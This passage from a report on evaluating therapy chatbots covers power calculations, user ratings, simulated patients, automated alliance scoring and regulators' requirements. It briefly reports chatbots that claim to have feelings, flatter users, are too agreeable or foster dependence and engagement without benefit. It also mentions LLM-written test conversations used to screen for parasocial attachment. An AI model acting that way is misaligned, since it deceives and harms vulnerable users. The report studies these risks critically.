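For the CanRelax correlation of 0.18, z is 0.182, so the study needs about 240 chatbot users with complete data. Only 42% of the CanRelax sample had complete data, and at that rate the study would have to enrol about 570 people.

| Expected *r* | Basis | Complete cases needed | Enrolment if 42% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Ash, depression | 85 | 200 |
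| 0.18 | CanRelax, total alliance | 240 | 570 |
| 0.13 | Ash, depression, if early improvement explains part of the link | 460 | 1,100 |
| 0.10 | CanRelax, bond only | 780 | 1,860 |

The 0.13 is only a guess, because it comes from the earlier example with invented values for early improvement. But it shows why a study planned around Ash's published 0.30 could be much too small once the analysis adjusts for early change.

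Keeping people in the study is usually better than enrolling more. If 80% completed it instead of 42%, enrolling 300 people would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.18, and there would be less reason to worry about how the people who dropped out felt.

Paying participants helps researchers get questionnaires completed, but paying them to chat makes the time they spend chatting a poor guide to whether they want to. In the Spring Health pilot, 95% of participants answered the final questionnaires. They could earn up to $275, including $50 a week for spending at least an hour with the chatbot. It would be better to pay only for questionnaires, including those completed by people who have stopped using the chatbot.

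With 240 complete cases in each group, the trial would also have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between the chatbot and the self-help text. That is close to the pooled effects on depression, although many of those came from easier comparisons. The trial would be far too small to test whether warmth reduces symptoms, which takes roughly 700 to 1,900 people per group. A developer who can't recruit that many should leave out the cooler version and study only whether alliance predicts outcomes. Otherwise, readers may take an inconclusive result as evidence that warmth makes no difference.

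### User ratings and retention

Few developers want to wait 20 weeks for results, and most already have user ratings and records of who came back. The Spring Health pilot is a useful test of both measures because Graupensperger compared people's first impressions with changes in their symptoms over two weeks. The correlations below adjust for initial symptoms, and positive numbers are favourable.

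| First impression | Correlation with improvement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its replies felt personalised | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.45 |
| It seemed professional | 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.42 |
| It understood my concerns and needs | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.39 |

Trust, emotional safety, comfort in sharing and feeling heard had no reliable link with improvement, although feeling heard and feeling safe were among the experiences most closely tied to a high rating of the alliance with the chatbot after a week. A similar pattern appears in online programmes, where a good fit between the person and the exercises has mattered more than the bond.

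The evidence is only suggestive. The pilot tested seven impressions on about 110 people, so one of the three links it found could easily be due to chance. It also had no control group. Graupensperger works for the company, but the results are not flattering, since fewer than one in ten participants strongly agreed that they liked using the chatbot.

Alliance scores also correlated at 0.81 with a general rating of the app's acceptability. The two measures shared about two-thirds of their variance, so a developer who already asks whether people like the app may learn little more by measuring alliance.

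Time spent, sessions, messages and days of use correlated only weakly with improvement (0.08 to 0.13), and none of the correlations was reliable, although the payments had limited how much use could vary. Retention is no better as a proxy for improvement, since people who left Clare early had rated it more highly than those who stayed. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Bradley Karlin of the federal health research agency ARPA-H told the meeting that insurers worry about generative tools promoting engagement without clinical value.

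### Simulated patients

A simulated patient is a language model instructed to play someone with a particular problem. Developers can use one to test many conversations without putting anyone at risk. *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) describes a sensible use of this method. Psychotherapists judged the chatbot's conversations with artificial users who had varied characteristics, and suggested improvements before any vulnerable person used the chatbot.

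Asking a language model to rate the alliance is much harder to justify. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) includes a 17-item "working alliance" questionnaire that a model answers about a therapist chatbot. The items include "The therapist shared its feelings with me" and "The therapist made me feel close to it." None covers agreement on goals or exercises. A chatbot could earn a high score by claiming to have feelings. The warmest models in the Oxford trial did this, among other things, but did not make people healthier.

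Even with a better questionnaire, a simulated patient has no depression to recover from. To validate its ratings, researchers would have to show that the chatbots it rates higher also reduce real people's symptoms more. No one appears to have published such a test. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), which uses synthetic help-seekers with set personalities, treats as an open question whether anything like the alliance with a human clinician develops with a language model. It also argues that researchers must first check that a simulated person shows its assigned personality.

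People can also play the patients. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), clinicians did this in 120 text conversations with two versions of a model that conducts a first psychiatric interview. They then filled in the WAI-SR, but for 50 of the conversations they marked every item "not applicable", explaining that questions about working together on longer-term goals didn't suit a single diagnostic interview. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because they filled in the WAI-SR first and completed the later questionnaires.

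That left usable scores for only 21 of the 60 matched pairs of conversations. The two versions averaged 2.45 and 2.48, but 21 pairs are far too few to show whether they differed. Both averages are roughly a point below the first-week scores that real users gave Woebot, Wysa and Clare. The tasks were different, but the gap is still a reason not to use a role-player's score as an estimate of real users' scores. The blank answers may be the most useful result, because a language model told to fill in every item would probably have produced a score anyway.

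### Alliance scores from transcripts

Language models can also estimate the alliance from real conversations, which spares users a questionnaire. *CARE* does this for counselling transcripts. It uses clients' own scores as the standard and adds experts' written reasons for each score, so a reader can see the evidence behind an estimate. Using these scores and reasons is better than simply asking a language model whether someone ought to feel understood.

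But a model that reproduces clients' ratings perfectly would still predict recovery no better than those ratings do, and an imperfect one will usually do worse. Suppose that the automated score has a correlation of 0.6 with users' own ratings, and that those ratings have a correlation of 0.30 with improvement. If the score has no other link with improvement, its correlation with improvement will be

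0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18

Detecting that would take about 240 people instead of 85. Transcripts may contain other useful information, such as whether the chatbot adapted an exercise to the person, but it would make more sense to score that directly. No one appears to have tested whether an automated alliance score for chatbot conversations predicts later symptoms.

Automated screening for unhealthy attachment is at an even earlier stage. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) had the language model Claude write 30 conversations. Ten showed a parasocial relationship (a one-sided attachment), ten showed only a flattering chatbot, and ten showed neither. Claude then judged each conversation five times after every turn.

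When a warning required all five judgements to agree, Claude identified all ten parasocial conversations and raised no false alarms. When three judgements were enough, it also flagged six of the ten conversations that were merely flattering. When one was enough, it flagged nine of the flattering conversations and three of the ordinary ones.

These results are encouraging but easy to overrate, because the same kind of model wrote and judged the conversations. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%. For now, a tool like this could help clinicians choose which conversations to read. To judge whether a user is dependent, they would also need to know whether the person is benefiting and still seeing friends.

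### What regulators ask for

The FDA has no specific rules for therapy chatbots yet. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The advisers at the November 2025 meeting therefore discussed a hypothetical product, a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

They wanted comparisons beyond waiting lists, few restrictions on who could take part, and outcomes that included functioning as well as the PHQ-9. They also asked how often such a device would miss a safety problem. The Spring Health pilot, an early study, was far from this standard. Only 184 of the 3,406 people screened were eligible, and people with recent suicidal thoughts were among those excluded. These restrictions are reasonable for a prototype, but they mean the pilot provides little evidence about how patients with major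 depression would fare.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) says that the relationship between engagement, symptoms and outcomes may not be well understood. For chatbots sold without a prescription, the advisers agreed that independent investigators should run high-quality trials over a substantial period.

Neither summary of the meeting lists alliance among the outcomes a trial should measure. Participants mostly discussed users' connection with chatbots as something to manage. The advisers wanted developers to monitor overuse and warn users about it, and they listed unhealthy parasocial relationships among the risks. Jacobson, who helped develop Therabot, agreed that people would form a therapeutic bond with such tools, but said a good design should direct that bond towards treatment rather than companionship.

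The FDA followed the meeting with a discussion paper in August 2026. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the paper's proposal, under which developers would first run standard tests of a device's knowledge and safety, then confirm the results clinically. The clinical confirmation could be a prospective study or something quicker, such as conversations with people trained to play patients.

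Role-play would not be enough to support a claim about alliance and recovery, for the reasons the psychiatric intake study illustrates. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that developers must test the finished product, not just the underlying model. It adds that the FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could reveal dependence that takes months to develop, but it can't replace a control group.

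These rules would apply only to products that count as medical devices. According to the FDA's briefing paper, most mental health apps are sold as wellness products, which the agency doesn't review. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI said at the meeting that tools like Ash could stay in that low-risk category and should not face overly prescriptive new rules.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical devices, and NICE decides whether the evidence justifies using them. Hopkin and colleagues found that 20 of the 78 studies behind NICE's decisions had no control group and 16 used a waiting list as the control. None was double-blind, and only 34 reported how they dealt with adverse events. NICE made two recommendations for routine use, 20 for use while developers gather more evidence, and 20 for research only.

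An alliance score doesn't measure what NICE most often asked about when it wanted more evidence. Its most common questions were what a technology costs to deliver and how it affects the use of other services, followed by how effective it is against a relevant comparison, and then what adverse events occur.

The British Standards Institution plans to publish more detailed advice in early 2027, in a code of practice for clinical studies of mental health technologies. MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* page says the code will cover control groups, follow-up periods, and measures of safety, effectiveness and engagement. Listing engagement separately from effectiveness is sensible because it makes it harder for a developer to present heavy use as a health benefit.

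### Reading the results together

The table below applies to a randomised comparison between a new version of a chatbot and the old one. "Unchanged" means the interval excludes any difference large enough to matter. If the interval is wide, the trial is inconclusive.

| Alliance | Symptoms | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| higher | better | the new version helps, though perhaps not through alliance | check whether alliance rose first |
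| higher | unchanged | people like it more but gain nothing extra | improve the exercises |
| higher | worse | it may be too agreeable or encourage dependence | withdraw it and read the conversations |
| unchanged | better | something other than alliance helped | find out which exercises people did |
| lower | better | it may challenge people more, to their benefit | check whether more people dropped out |
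| higher | better until access ended, then worse again | it gave comfort but few lasting skills | teach skills that people can use without it |
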